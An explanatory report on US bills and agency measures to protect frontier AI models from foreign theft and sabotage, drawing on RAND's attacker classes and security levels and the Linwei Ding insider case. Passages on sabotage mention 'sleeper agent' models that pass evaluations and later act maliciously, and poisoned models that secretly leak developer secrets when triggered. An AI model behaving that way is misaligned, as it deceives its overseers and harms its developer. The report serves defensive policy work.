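# US legislative proposals to protect frontier AI systems from theft and sabotage by foreign adversaries

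## What there is to steal or damage, and how Congress can act

A frontier model is an AI model that is among the most capable when it is built. American companies such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI build many of them, and since 2025 members of the US Congress have proposed several ways to stop foreign states from stealing or sabotaging them. Some proposals would have an intelligence agency write security guidance. Others would put security terms into defence contracts, punish foreign firms that copy models through their public interfaces, or place duties on developers. In December 2025, Congress enacted part of the best-known proposal in a reduced form, but it has not enacted the others.

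### How a developer makes and runs a model

Training starts from an architecture, a plan for how many adjustable numbers, called weights, the model will contain and how a computer will combine them. The weights are random at first. A program gives the model a passage of text, has it predict the next token (a word or part of one), measures the error, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. Thousands of specialised chips repeat this step for weeks or months over an enormous body of text. Further training on worked examples, human ratings and tasks with checkable answers then turns the text predictor into a system that follows instructions.

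To run the finished model, a server loads the weights and converts the user's request into tokens. It then repeatedly computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one and adds it to the text. Customers of a closed model never get access to the weights. They send requests to the developer's servers through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets one program call another, and they get text back.

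The economic case for stealing a model's weights is that the thief avoids the high cost of training and pays only the low cost of running the model. RAND (2024), a nonprofit research organisation, cited estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-4 took thousands of chip-years of computing, at a reported cost of $78 million, and that training Google's Gemini Ultra cost nearly $200 million. It put the cost of running such a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens. At that price, $78 million would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens of output.

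### The assets

The weights are the first thing to protect because, as RAND argues, they combine the computing power, data and improvements in method that a rival would otherwise have to assemble separately. A frontier model's weights run to terabytes, so an unauthorised transfer is easier to notice than the theft of a document.

Unlike model weights, algorithmic insights, the methods and design knowledge behind a model, are small enough for an engineer to carry out in their head, and many more employees need to know them. *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, a 2025 opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, reports that an intruder got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and that the breach exposed details of how the company designed its systems. Stolen insights are worth less than stolen weights to a thief without the chips to train a model,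 but they may be worth more to a well-equipped laboratory because they improve every model it builds afterwards. The source code that trains and serves a model is compact like the insights, but a recipient can use it directly, as with weights.

Training data is less obviously a secret. Developers scrape much of it from public sources or buy it from suppliers, who may have other customers. *America Must Protect Its Training Data* (Dagher, 2026) describes American firms that sell training data to Chinese laboratories, which therefore don't need to steal that data. The last asset is the data centre, which holds the weights while a model trains and while it runs. An intruder there can copy a model, and an attacker who disables the site can halt a training run or cut off users.

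Developers have not released some of their most valuable models. The Cipher Brief centres its case on these "internal models" because developers use some of them to speed up AI research.

### Why nobody can recall a copied set of weights

Copying a model's weights leaves the original file in place, so the developer may learn of the theft late or never. While a model runs only on its developer's servers, the developer can watch for misuse, close an account or switch the model off, but it can do none of this to a copy on someone else's machines. The copy will still refuse dangerous requests as it was trained to, but whoever holds the weights can train it to stop refusing. RAND lists only two other things a thief needs: the computing power to run the model, and its architecture, which the thief might infer from the structure of the weights.

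RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its day leaked irreversibly. It pointed to press reports about a model from Meta in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in 2024. No foreign state was behind these leaks. Once copies are circulating, a court order against one holder does nothing about the other copies.

A leak of model weights cannot be reversed, but the weights may lose value with time. Representative Pat Harrigan, a sponsor of one of the bills, puts the American lead at six to 12 months, as Johnson (2026) reported in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*. If that is right, a stolen commercial model would be unremarkable within about a year. But a model that can help someone build a biological weapon remains dangerous after better models overtake it, which is the stronger reason to treat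 the loss of weights as permanent. This argument applies only to closed models, because guarding a particular copy is pointless once the developer has published the weights for anyone to download.

### Theft, sabotage and distillation

Theft means acquiring or copying a model, its weights, its design or the knowledge behind it without authorisation. In 2024 the Justice Department indicted a former Google software engineer on charges of stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026).

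Sabotage is deliberate damage to an AI system's integrity or availability, such as tampering with training data or disabling a data centre. The Cipher Brief gives the example of an experiment in which researchers built "sleeper agent" models that passed evaluations by appearing harmless and later behaved maliciously. An adversary who could plant such behaviour in a model intended for a power grid or a weapons programme could do harm without stealing anything.

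Distillation is the training of one model on the outputs of another. Developers routinely distil their own models; the Chinese company DeepSeek did so to move the reasoning ability of its large R1 model into smaller ones. Bills in Congress target unauthorised distillation, which some of them call a model extraction attack. On 8 September 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six Chinese companies of it in a joint advisory. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) names them as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. MeriTalk reports that the activity involved billions of tokens over millions of interactions with versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. Such campaigns typically use hundreds of throwaway or resold accounts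 under false identities to get round the developers' ban on users in certain countries.

Distillation produces a different model without transferring the original's weights, and the new model imitates the original best on the kinds of question the copier asked. The copier must also pay for training, although Harrigan estimates that this costs 5 to 10 per cent of what the American developer spends. Distillation works only on models that answer outside requests, so an unreleased model is safe from it unless someone has already broken in.

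Whether distillation counts as theft depends partly on how a bill is worded. The *Advanced AI Security Readiness Act* (2025) includes the "exploitation of public interfaces" as a means of technology theft, along with cyber attacks and insider threats (people who misuse legitimate access). Other bills define distillation separately and set specific penalties for it.

### How a bill becomes law, and why small ones travel inside large ones

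Only a member of the House or the Senate can introduce a bill. It gets a number, with the prefix H.R. in the House and S. in the Senate, and goes to the committee that handles its subject. Representative Darin LaHood and three colleagues introduced the Advanced AI Security Readiness Act as H.R. 3919 on 11 June 2025, and it went to the House intelligence committee. Senators Mark Kelly and Todd Young introduced a Senate companion, S. 3202, the *Advanced Artificial Intelligence Security Readiness Act of 2025*, on 19 November.

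Most bills get no further. The committee's chair decides which bills it will take up. The committee may then hold a hearing and a markup, a meeting at which members vote on amendments and on whether to send the bill to the full chamber. The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, H.R. 8283, cleared this step when the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted for it on 22 April 2026, according to the Congressional Budget Office's cost estimate for the bill (2026). The FRONTIER Act, which would put duties on AI developers, had not cleared it by late August, when Representative Suhas Subramanyam was still pressing for a September markup, according to *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026).

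The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025) explains how floor procedure differs between the two chambers. The House passes most bills under a fast procedure that allows 40 minutes of debate and no floor amendments, and requires a two-thirds majority. House leaders set special terms for other bills, which need only a simple majority. In the Senate, any member can prolong debate, and ending it usually takes 60 of the 100 votes and several days. Both chambers must then agree to an identical text. The President has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto it, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

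A bill of a few pages rarely justifies days of Senate time, but its sponsors can add it to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence policy law, which does. WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025) describes the version for fiscal year 2026 as "must-pass" legislation of more than 3,000 pages, and adding one more section to a text of that size takes its sponsors little effort. The Intelligence Authorization Act (IAA), the equivalent for the intelligence agencies, often passes inside the NDAA and can carry small provisions in the same way.

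Congress enacted part of the NSA proposal, H.R. 3919, through the 2026 NDAA. Crowell & Moring's *The FY 2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2025) records that President Trump signed the act on 18 December 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) says that Section 6601 requires the NSA to write guidance on defending AI against theft or sabotage by foreign states. A January 2026 copy of AGORA, a database of AI laws, still correctly listed H.R. 3919 as not enacted, because the bill itself had not become law. Readers who look up only the bill will therefore conclude that Congress did nothing, while those who read only that "the NSA plan passed" may assume that the whole bill became law.

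Sponsors who take this route tie their provision to disputes unrelated to AI. The House passed its NDAA for fiscal year 2027 by only 216 votes to 212 on 22 July 2026, with most Democrats opposed because of the war in Iran, and Senate Democrats had blocked the Senate version the week before. House Republicans also arranged to attach a disputed voting bill (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) was still comparing the House-passed text with the Senate Armed Services Committee's version. The Senate intelligence committee had sent its own authorisation bill for 2027 to the floor on 20 May.

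The 119th Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Any bill that has not passed by then expires, and a sponsor would have to reintroduce it in the next Congress, where it would start over in committee.

### The agencies

Four parts of the executive branch recur in these measures. The NSA, which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks, writes security guidance through its AI Security Center. Congress wrote the center into law in the previous year's NDAA, according to Lawfare. The Commerce Department licenses exports and keeps the Entity List of foreign parties to whom exports need a licence. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of Commerce's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests frontier models and works with developers on voluntary standards. The Pentagon sets security requirements for the companies that sell it AI.

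The Commerce Department can also act without a new law. In January 2025 it issued a rule controlling exports of the weights of the most advanced closed models, and in May 2025 it announced it was rescinding the rule. It used its export powers again in a 2026 letter to Anthropic.

### The measures by date

| Date | Measure | Status |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Commerce Department export rule covering model weights | Rescinded (announced May 2025) |
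| 11 June 2025 | Advanced AI Security Readiness Act, H.R. 3919 | Proposed |
| 19 November 2025 | Senate companion, S. 3202 | Proposed |
| 18 December 2025 | Section 6601 of the 2026 NDAA: NSA security guidance | Enacted |
| 18 December 2025 | Section 1513 of the 2026 NDAA: security requirements for the Pentagon's AI contractors | Enacted |
| 22 April 2026 | Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, H.R. 8283 | Proposed; approved in committee on this date |
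| 16 June 2026 | The same act, as an amendment to a larger House bill | Proposed |
| August 2026 | FRONTIER Act | Proposed; awaiting markup late that month |
| 22 October 2026 | AI Cyber Defense Act: voluntary NIST standards against distillation | Proposed |

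## The threat model: RAND's account of theft, and what sabotage adds

The usual scale for describing how well a developer protects its models comes from RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and five colleagues. They sorted attackers into five classes, listed 38 ways of getting at a model's weights, estimated how likely each class was to succeed with each one, and described the defences that would stop each class. They covered only the theft of weights, but a second RAND team addressed the theft of algorithmic insights in 2026. Both reports largely leave out sabotage.

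### Five classes of attacker

RAND ranks attacks by the people, time and money behind them. Each class can do everything a weaker class can. The third column below gives the sum of the scores RAND published for each class.

| Attacker | Resources for one operation | Routes (of 38) with at least a 60% chance of success | Level meant to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | 0 | SL1 |
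| Professional opportunist | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | 2 | SL2 |
| Crime syndicate or insider | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with access | 13 | SL3 |
| Standard state operation | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million | 18 | SL4 |
| Top-priority state operation | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion | 29 | SL5 |

Insiders are in the same class as crime syndicates because defending against either takes about the same investment, but the two otherwise have little in common. A disgruntled researcher may have no budget but already has building access and login credentials.

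RAND estimates that a leading state can run more than 100 standard operations a year but only a handful of top-priority ones. The top-priority operations draw on decades of accumulated access and on methods years ahead of anything publicly known.

### Thirty-eight routes to the weights

The routes fall into nine categories, and four are ordinary computer intrusion. An attacker can run unauthorised code by exploiting software flaws, take over an employee's login, break the access control system, or bypass it, for instance by finding a forgotten copy of the weights on a less protected machine. A fifth category covers weaknesses specific to AI, such as tampering with machine-learning software and distilling the model through its own interface. The other four are eavesdropping and similar ways of reaching guarded data; physical entry, from planting a device to an armed raid; compromised suppliers;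 and human intelligence, which means bribery, extortion or getting an agent hired.

Attackers have used nearly all of these methods against real targets. Strength in one category does not make up for weakness in another. Excellent software security, for example, won't protect a developer whose technician takes a bribe.

How much of an advantage states have over criminals depends on the route of attack. RAND's experts gave an amateur a 40 to 60 per cent chance of tricking an employee into giving up access, and a crime syndicate more than 80 per cent, so a state has little advantage there. They gave a syndicate a 20 per cent chance or less of getting an agent hired, compared with 40 to 60 per cent for a standard state operation and more than 80 per cent for a top-priority one. Nine routes in the table are feasible only for states, although RAND puts the number at eight in its text. They include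 evading a building's access controls and breaking into protected hardware.

### How far the estimates are judgement

The scores are expert opinion, not measured rates. RAND interviewed 32 people. Fourteen worked at frontier AI companies, eight of them in security. Six came from government national security work, six from the wider security industry, four were independent AI experts who had worked at frontier developers, and two specialised in insider threats. RAND asked them for scores from 1 to 5, showed them the draft results, and revised the results after workshops where the experts could debate one another. Most of the experts commented on fewer than half of the routes, and some gave ranges or remarks instead of single scores. The published scores are therefore a rough midpoint of opinion, not an arithmetic average.

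Each score gives a range for the probability that a single operation succeeds by that route against an average technology company with only basic defences. A 1 means up to 20 per cent and a 5 means more than 80 per cent. An operation counts as successful if it gets closer to the weights, even if it doesn't steal them. A top-priority operation with 29 promising routes still has to combine several of them without anyone noticing. But attackers can also try again. If a route has a 20 per cent chance of success and an attacker makes ten independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 89 per cent.

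The experts largely agreed about ordinary hacking and weaker attackers, but disagreed about state attackers and about spying, physical entry and attacks through suppliers. On attacks specific to AI, most agreed only that the uncertainty was large. Outsiders cannot settle these disputes by looking at past attacks, because many of the national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of well-resourced state operations they knew of had never become public. This is one reason RAND suspects its scores understate the threat.

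At least one of the experts' estimates already looks low. They gave distillation a 20 to 40 per cent chance even in a standard state operation, but by September 2026 American agencies were accusing six Chinese companies of doing it at scale. RAND had noted that this kind of attack could change very rapidly.

### The five security levels

A security level describes a system that can probably stop the matching class of attacker. RAND lists minimum measures for each level, and each level includes all the measures from the levels below it.

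SL1 is ordinary good practice. The developer encrypts the weights, limits and logs access to them, installs software updates within about two weeks, and makes staff with sensitive access log in with a second factor, such as a code sent to a phone. SL2 applies the fundamentals more thoroughly. The weights stay on servers and never go onto laptops, staff log in with physical security keys, an outside firm tests the defenses by trying to break in, and a response team is on call at all hours. RAND doesn't design SL2 to stop insiders, whom it calls one of the biggest risks for a developer at that level.

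At SL3, the developer must assume that an attacker may already be inside. Researchers no longer read the weights directly, but work through software that makes them hard to copy. At most 20 people can make a full copy, and several people, including a senior executive, must approve each one. Everyone has a background check, and staff with access to the weights undergo further screening every six months. The developer also has two independent layers of defence, so that one can fail completely without exposing the weights.

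At SL4, the developer also distrusts ordinary software and general-purpose hardware. It keeps the weights on physically separate systems, where hardware limits how fast data can leave, for example with low-capacity cables. Staff leave phones and laptops outside. Where the technology allows, the chips decrypt the weights only within a sealed part of the processor, a technique called confidential computing. The security team has about 100 people, at least ten of whom have dealt with state attackers first-hand, and it can veto product decisions. The developer vets its investors and keeps four independent layers of defence.

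SL5 requires eight layers of security. The weights must stay on a network with no outside connection, or inside purpose-built devices that can run a model but cannot release its weights. Protection must match what the government requires for its most secret intelligence. The developer must make its own hardware and software or buy them from an extremely reliable source. In 2024 RAND judged that nobody could yet achieve SL5 and that a developer would probably need help from national security agencies to reach it.

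The experts agreed on what SL1 and SL2 should contain and argued over details of SL3. For SL4 and SL5, they disagreed on the basics. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Some insisted that a few dozen people at most should have access to the weights, while others thought that limit unnecessary or impractical. The most disputed measures were those that would slow down research. RAND therefore presents the levels as a guide for security teams, not a standard, and a later RAND report considers how to check compliance.

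### What a limit on outgoing data can do

Suppose a model has a trillion weights and the developer stores each one in a single byte. The file is then one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. An intruder who could copy it out at 100 megabits per second would finish in about 22 hours. At 1 megabit per second, the transfer would have to run for about 93 days, which would give the security team much more time to notice it.

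RAND suggests a far stricter limit for SL4, under which the data leaving a protected system in a year should not exceed about 5 per cent of the size of the weights. For the one-terabyte model, that is 50 gigabytes a year, so a full copy would take 20 years.

But a thief may not need the full file. Models still work reasonably well when each weight is rounded to four bits, which halves the size. Many large models also consist of partly separate "experts", only some of which handle any given token. RAND warns that a quarter of such a model might be enough to give a thief dangerous capabilities. A quarter of the rounded copy is 125 gigabytes, which would take under three hours to transfer at 100 megabits per second and about 12 days at 1 megabit per second. RAND therefore advises developers to set their limits as if the model were at least ten times smaller than it is.

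A limit on outgoing data also restricts answers to customers, which leave by the same route as stolen weights would. If a token takes up about four bytes, a limit of 50 gigabytes a year allows 12.5 billion tokens. Four customers each receiving 100 tokens a second around the clock would use that up, so a popular service could not run under the limit. The developer could apply the limit to each server separately, but an attacker who controlled 20 servers could then take a different twentieth of the model from each and have all of it within a year. RAND's experts argued heatedly about this measure. Some thought it extremely useful and cheap in practice, while others thought it ineffective and harmful to legitimate work. It is easier to justify for storage and research systems, which don't serve millions of customers.

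Even a strict limit covers only bulk copying over a network. It does not stop an employee who walks out with a drive, a customer who distils the model from its ordinary answers, or an intruder who uses a stolen password to run the model where it is. It also would not catch the theft of an idea that can be written down in a paragraph.

### Why algorithmic insights are harder to contain

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) extended the framework to all insights that are not already public, whether they concern a model's architecture, its training or the way it runs. Its evidence is thinner than the earlier report's and comes mainly from 20 specialists, ten at a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten who contributed separately. The specialists marked each attack as feasible or not, and the researchers converted the totals into scores on a five-point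 scale.

Insights are valuable because they keep making AI development more efficient. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months, a nearly threefold gain each year. A thief who lacks the chips, data and engineers to use a stolen method can still sell it to someone who has them. But some insights lose their value within weeks because a rival discovers them independently.

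A developer can keep weights in a few known places, but insights are scattered through code, design documents, chat messages, slides and people's memories. An employee can take documents that contain them, as prosecutors said the former Google engineer Linwei Ding did. Outsiders can sometimes infer a technique from how a product behaves. Even important ideas can be easy to steal. Workshop participants pointed out that someone could have leaked the attention mechanism, the core of nearly all current language models, in a phone call or a conversation at a party.

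The catalogue for stealing insights lists 44 routes in the same nine categories. Six are new, including recruiting former employees, drawing a researcher out in conversation, and reading a screen over someone's shoulder. The specialists worried most about human intelligence (spying through people). They thought even amateurs could exploit several simple weaknesses, such as exposed passwords or a badly configured system. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add a risk that hardly existed a few years ago. A coding assistant with access to all of a developer's code may show an employee material from a project they have no permission to see.

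Their main remedy is to divide up the knowledge. They propose five security levels for insights, parallel to those for weights. At the second level, teams share sensitive work only with colleagues who need it. At the third, each sensitive project has its own access list and confidentiality agreement, and staff may not use personal devices for research. The fourth adds encryption between projects, rules on foreign travel and reviews of employees' social media posts. At the fifth, nobody may work on more than one of the most sensitive projects, nobody works remotely, and staff might live on site.

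These restrictions fall on people whose work depends on combining ideas, so protecting insights hinders research more than protecting a file does. The specialists mostly accepted that strong measures were necessary and expensive, but disagreed about whether a given secret justified them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues leave that decision to each developer, and suggest that a developer might reasonably protect its weights at the fourth level and its insights at the second.

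### What sabotage adds

Unlike a thief, a saboteur usually has to put something into a developer's systems rather than take something out, and sometimes needs no access at all. RAND left training-data poisoning out of its catalogue because it seldom helps anyone steal weights. It also set aside the wider problem of keeping models intact and available.

Training data is the most exposed point. Developers collect much of it from public websites, so an attacker may be able to plant material without breaking in anywhere. The "sleeper agent" experiment that The Cipher Brief cites shows why tests might miss the effects. But the researchers in that experiment controlled the training, and an attacker who can only plant material on web pages has a harder job. Poisoning can also be used for theft, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe an attack in which tampered data causes a finished model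 to collect its developer's secrets and pass them on when triggered.

An attacker can also tamper with the code that trains or runs a model, including the free software that developers build on but outsiders maintain. In 2024 an engineer discovered a backdoor hidden in xz, a compression tool common on Linux systems. RAND lists the case as an example of a supply-chain attack. At SL3, two people must approve any change to sensitive code, and at SL4, a change to the software guarding the weights must wait at least 24 hours so that more people can see it. Both rules slow down sabotage as well as theft.

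The weights themselves are another target. Anthropic's (2026) proposed framework for regulating advanced AI counts both the theft of weights and their deliberate, malicious modification as critical safety incidents. A developer can fairly easily find changes to a finished model by keeping a secure reference copy and regularly comparing the two. During training, the developer has no such reference because the weights change at every step.

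Hardware is harder to inspect than software. A doctored chip or network card could leak data, corrupt calculations or fail at a chosen moment. RAND expects a developer at SL4 to have all its hardware audited, and names network cards and AI chips as particularly large gaps. The specialists consulted for the insights report thought amateurs and lone professionals would find tampering with hardware much harder than tampering with software, because it takes physical access or a relationship with a manufacturer. States are more likely to have both.

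Finally, an attacker who only wants to halt a training run can attack the data centre instead of the model. A data centre needs continuous electricity and cooling, and the developer often controls neither the power station nor the lines. RAND cites the American intelligence agencies' 2023 assessment that several foreign services could penetrate and disrupt critical infrastructure in the United States. RAND's security levels offer limited help against such attacks because they are designed to keep the weights secret. At SL5, the developer accepts longer outages to protect the weights, for instance by refusing to connect a repair engineer's laptop to the isolated network.

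Stuxnet, the best-known precedent, combined several of these methods. The malicious program, discovered in 2010, damaged uranium centrifuges in Iran by changing their speed while the operators' screens showed normal readings. The plant's control systems had no internet connection. According to press reports that RAND cites, hacked suppliers and a recruited insider helped get the program in.

Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads a task force of about 40 people from across the industry working towards SL5, argues in *Security* (2025) that sabotage will matter more as the race tightens. A country that has caught up has less reason to steal its rival's models and may have more reason to damage them, especially once AI systems do much of the research that produces their successors, because a delay of weeks could then decide who stays ahead. This argument depends on a forecast that AI research will speed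 itself up very quickly, and is weaker if progress is gradual. She also argues that a thief who knows how a developer builds its models can sabotage them more precisely, a point that doesn't depend on the forecast.

Theft and sabotage also differ in how they can be detected. Stealing weights over a network requires moving a very large file, which a security team can watch for. A power cut is obvious within seconds, although finding out who caused it may take months. Covert sabotage may produce neither a suspicious transfer nor an outage. Thiergart describes tampering with gradual effects, where a model performs worse than it should and uses up computing time. Because training runs can also go badly for innocent reasons, a developer may spend weeks looking for a bug before suspecting sabotage.

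A developer can recover from sabotage more easily than from theft, if it finds the tampering. It can go back to a clean copy and train again, losing the time since the damage began, but it has no comparable remedy once someone else has the weights. Background checks, two-person approval, guarded buildings and vetted suppliers protect against both threats. Encryption and limits on outgoing data do little against sabotage, so a law or guidance document that covers only the secrecy of weights would leave much of the sabotage threat in place.

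### How AI changes the attackers

RAND defined its classes by headcount and budget, but AI now lets small groups do work that used to take large ones. Thiergart noted that by May 2025 someone had used OpenAI's o3 model to find a previously unknown flaw in the core of the Linux operating system. *The AI Security Landscape*, from an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, reports that by 2026 leading AI agents could carry out complex hacking tasks on their own and discover new flaws. The Forum regards this as the continuation of a long trend, not a sudden jump.

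*Closing the AI Security Gap* (2026), an essay on the security of unreleased models, reports that the time between the discovery of a software flaw and a confirmed way to exploit it fell from an average of 9.7 months in 2022 to ten hours by the spring of 2026. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026), which covers misuse of its Claude models between December 2025 and August 2026, finds less risk in the writing of exploits than in attackers working faster and more widely at every stage of an intrusion, with fewer resources.

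Some of RAND's numbers are therefore out of date. Its experts gave an amateur no more than a 20 per cent chance of finding and using an unknown flaw, and a lone professional 20 to 40 per cent. The defences are out of date too. A developer at SL3 may take up to seven days to install a critical update on customer-facing systems, which is a long time if a working attack can exist within ten hours.

AI helps much less with bribing a technician, placing an agent or storming a building. A small group with good models may match a state's hackers but not its spies. Defenders have the same tools, and OpenAI gives vetted security teams models with fewer restrictions on cybersecurity work. But a defender has to test and install a patch on every affected system, while an attacker needs only one that is still unpatched.

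### Where the leading developers stand

Developers don't publish a rating on RAND's scale, so the estimates come from outsiders. In May 2025 Thiergart thought, based on her own dealings with the companies, that most frontier developers were just finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. She thought a few might have begun on SL4 and some were much further behind. A year later *Closing the AI Security Gap* put them broadly at SL3, also without an audit.

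Anthropic has published more detail about its security than most developers. Its February 2026 risk report described ten controls, including limits on outgoing data, a second employee's approval for access to weights, and a ban on unapproved software on staff computers. Anthropic designed these controls to stop most attackers who lack state backing, but not states with advanced capabilities or "sophisticated insiders", meaning people with standing access to systems that process weights or who can request temporary access. It wrote that stopping these two groups would take more investment in security than it had made so far.

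This makes an overall rating of SL3 look slightly generous. RAND's SL3 is supposed to stop insiders, and its example is a senior member of the research team, whom Anthropic's definition would probably exclude. (Anthropic calls its standard ASL-3, for AI Safety Level, which is easy to confuse with SL3.) But some of Anthropic's controls belong to a higher level. RAND asks for approved-software lists only at SL4. It also asks for limits on outgoing data at that level, although it wants hardware to enforce them, while Anthropic enforces them in its network. A single rating doesn't show this mix of strengths and weaknesses.

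Recent security lapses at Anthropic were mundane. In March 2026 it exposed information about an unreleased model, Mythos Preview, through a misconfigured website system, and later that month it accidentally published the source code of its Claude Code product. In April it learned that a few contractors at data-labelling firms had exploited a flaw to obtain a key to its models. The contractors could reach Mythos Preview for about two weeks, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Nobody took any weights. Anthropic contained the incident within 90 minutes of learning of it and closed the entry point the same day. The contractors got in through a supplier with legitimate access, which is one of the routes RAND lists, and they did not need a state's backing.

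Plans for higher levels are vague. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that Anthropic's current safety policy includes SL4 in its recommendations for the whole industry. According to the critical essay *AI companies aren't planning to secure*, Google DeepMind's plan recommends roughly SL4 for when humans are basically out of AI research, but gives no details that would let outsiders judge whether the company will be ready. RAND warns that some measures at the top of its scale take years to put in place, so a developer that doesn't start until it has a dangerous model will be too late.

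### Can anything stop a top-priority operation?

The most sceptical of RAND's experts held that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. RAND made a narrower claim in 2024, that off-the-shelf products and standard practice could not protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state. The record supports the sceptics, since American intelligence agencies, Google and Microsoft have all suffered serious breaches despite spending more on security than almost anyone. If the sceptics are right, a law that obliged developers to meet a high standard would take a great deal of time away from their research and still fail against the attacker that worries Congress most.

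Thiergart replies that better security makes attacks require far more resources, even if it cannot rule them out. RAND's figures support this. A leading state can run more than 100 standard operations a year but only a handful of top-priority ones, so a developer at SL4 would stop most of the operations that state could mount and force it to use one of its few top-priority ones. Delaying theft also helps. If the American lead is six to 12 months, as Harrigan estimates, weights that take an extra year to steal are much less useful when they arrive.

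That reply is good for most models but weaker for the few that matter most. A state would probably give top priority to a system that could automate AI research or help build a biological weapon, and for those the sceptics' doubt stands until someone builds and tests an SL5 system. Work on one has begun. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is a first attempt to turn SL5 into requirements for data centres, and it takes researchers' productivity into account. Anthropic has built prototypes of its main research systems with no outside network connection to find out how much they would slow its staff, though it put little work into the physical security that would go with them. It plans to run some models in isolated environments soon.

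Government practice won't transfer easily. Thiergart points out that frontier developers employ many foreign citizens whom they could not replace, that security clearances take too long, and that few engineers would agree to move to a guarded site in the desert. She also leaves open whether a model under SL5 protection could serve outside customers at all. To make that possible, RAND proposes the purpose-built device that runs a model without releasing its weights, but in 2024 the device still needed research and development.

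## An insider theft tried in court: United States v. Linwei Ding

Court records describe one theft from a leading AI developer in detail. Linwei Ding, a software engineer Google hired in 2019, worked on the software that runs its supercomputing data centres. His job gave him legitimate access to confidential documents about those centres, so he did not have to hack anything. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco found that he had stolen trade secrets to benefit China's government. In August the judge threw out the part of the verdict about China, and the Senate is considering a bill that would make that part much easier to prove.

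### How the files left Google

The Justice Department's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), the second, fuller version of the charges, dates Ding's first upload to 21 May 2022. He copied text from Google's documents into the Notes application on his company laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal cloud account. Google logged certain transfers out of its network, but Ding's method helped him escape immediate detection, presumably because each PDF was a new file rather than a copy of one of Google's. He continued uploading files until 2 May 2023.

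Within a month of the first upload, the head of Rongshu, a young Beijing technology company, offered Ding the post of chief technology officer at about $14,800 a month. Ding spent October 2022 to March 2023 in China and joined fundraising meetings for Rongshu. By the end of May 2023 he had founded his own company in Shanghai, Zhisuan, which proposed to build software for managing large clusters of AI chips. That November he pitched it to investors in Beijing at a conference run by MiraclePlus, a Chinese start-up programme. A few days later he circulated a document with this plan for Google's computing platform: "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". He did not tell Google about either company.

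Google first caught Ding in December 2023, when he uploaded more files to a second personal account while in China. He told an investigator that he wanted a record of his own work and had no intention of leaving. On 8 December he signed a statement that he had permanently deleted everything, but he did not mention the more than 1,000 files in the first account. Six days later he booked a one-way flight to Beijing for 7 January, and on 26 December he resigned.

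Around 29 December Google learned that Ding had pitched investors in Beijing as Zhisuan's chief executive. It cut off his access, searched the record of his network activity and found the earlier uploads, the first of which he had made more than 19 months before. Security footage showed a colleague scanning Ding's badge at the office on three days when Ding was in China. FBI agents searched his home on 6 January 2024, the day before his flight, and obtained the contents of his cloud accounts a week later.

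Google's logs had contained the evidence all along. The company also restricted the documents to staff whose jobs related to them, including Ding. Narrower access, which RAND's researchers recommend for algorithmic insights, might have helped, because Ding worked on software for graphics processing units (GPUs) and most of the categories of secrets he took concerned other hardware.

### What he took

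Prosecutors counted 1,255 documents with an estimated 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. The Wire China reports 105 alleged trade secrets. The Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* reports more than 2,000 pages, which probably covers only the documents that contained those secrets.

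The indictment sorts the trade secrets into seven categories. Three concern the tensor processing unit (TPU), an AI chip that Google designs for itself, and the software that runs it. Two cover the machines and software Google built around the GPUs it buys from another company. The last two concern a custom network card that moves data quickly between machines.

All of this is computing infrastructure. Prosecutors did not accuse Ding of taking the weights of Gemini or any other model. Someone with his documents could build a better data centre, but would still need chips, training data and engineers to produce a model.

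### Two offences and a missing link to Beijing

The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 created both offences in the case. For either one, prosecutors must prove that the defendant knowingly stole, copied or received a trade secret. A trade secret is information that is valuable because others don't know it and that its owner has taken reasonable steps to protect. The offences differ mainly in what the defendant must have intended.

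| | Theft of trade secrets (section 1832) | Economic espionage (section 1831) |
|---|---|---|
| Who was to benefit | Anyone other than the owner, economically | A foreign government, or its instrumentality or agent |
| Harm to the owner | The defendant must have intended or known of it | No proof needed |
| Link to interstate or foreign commerce | Required | Not required |
| Maximum for each count | 10 years and $250,000 | 15 years and $5 million |

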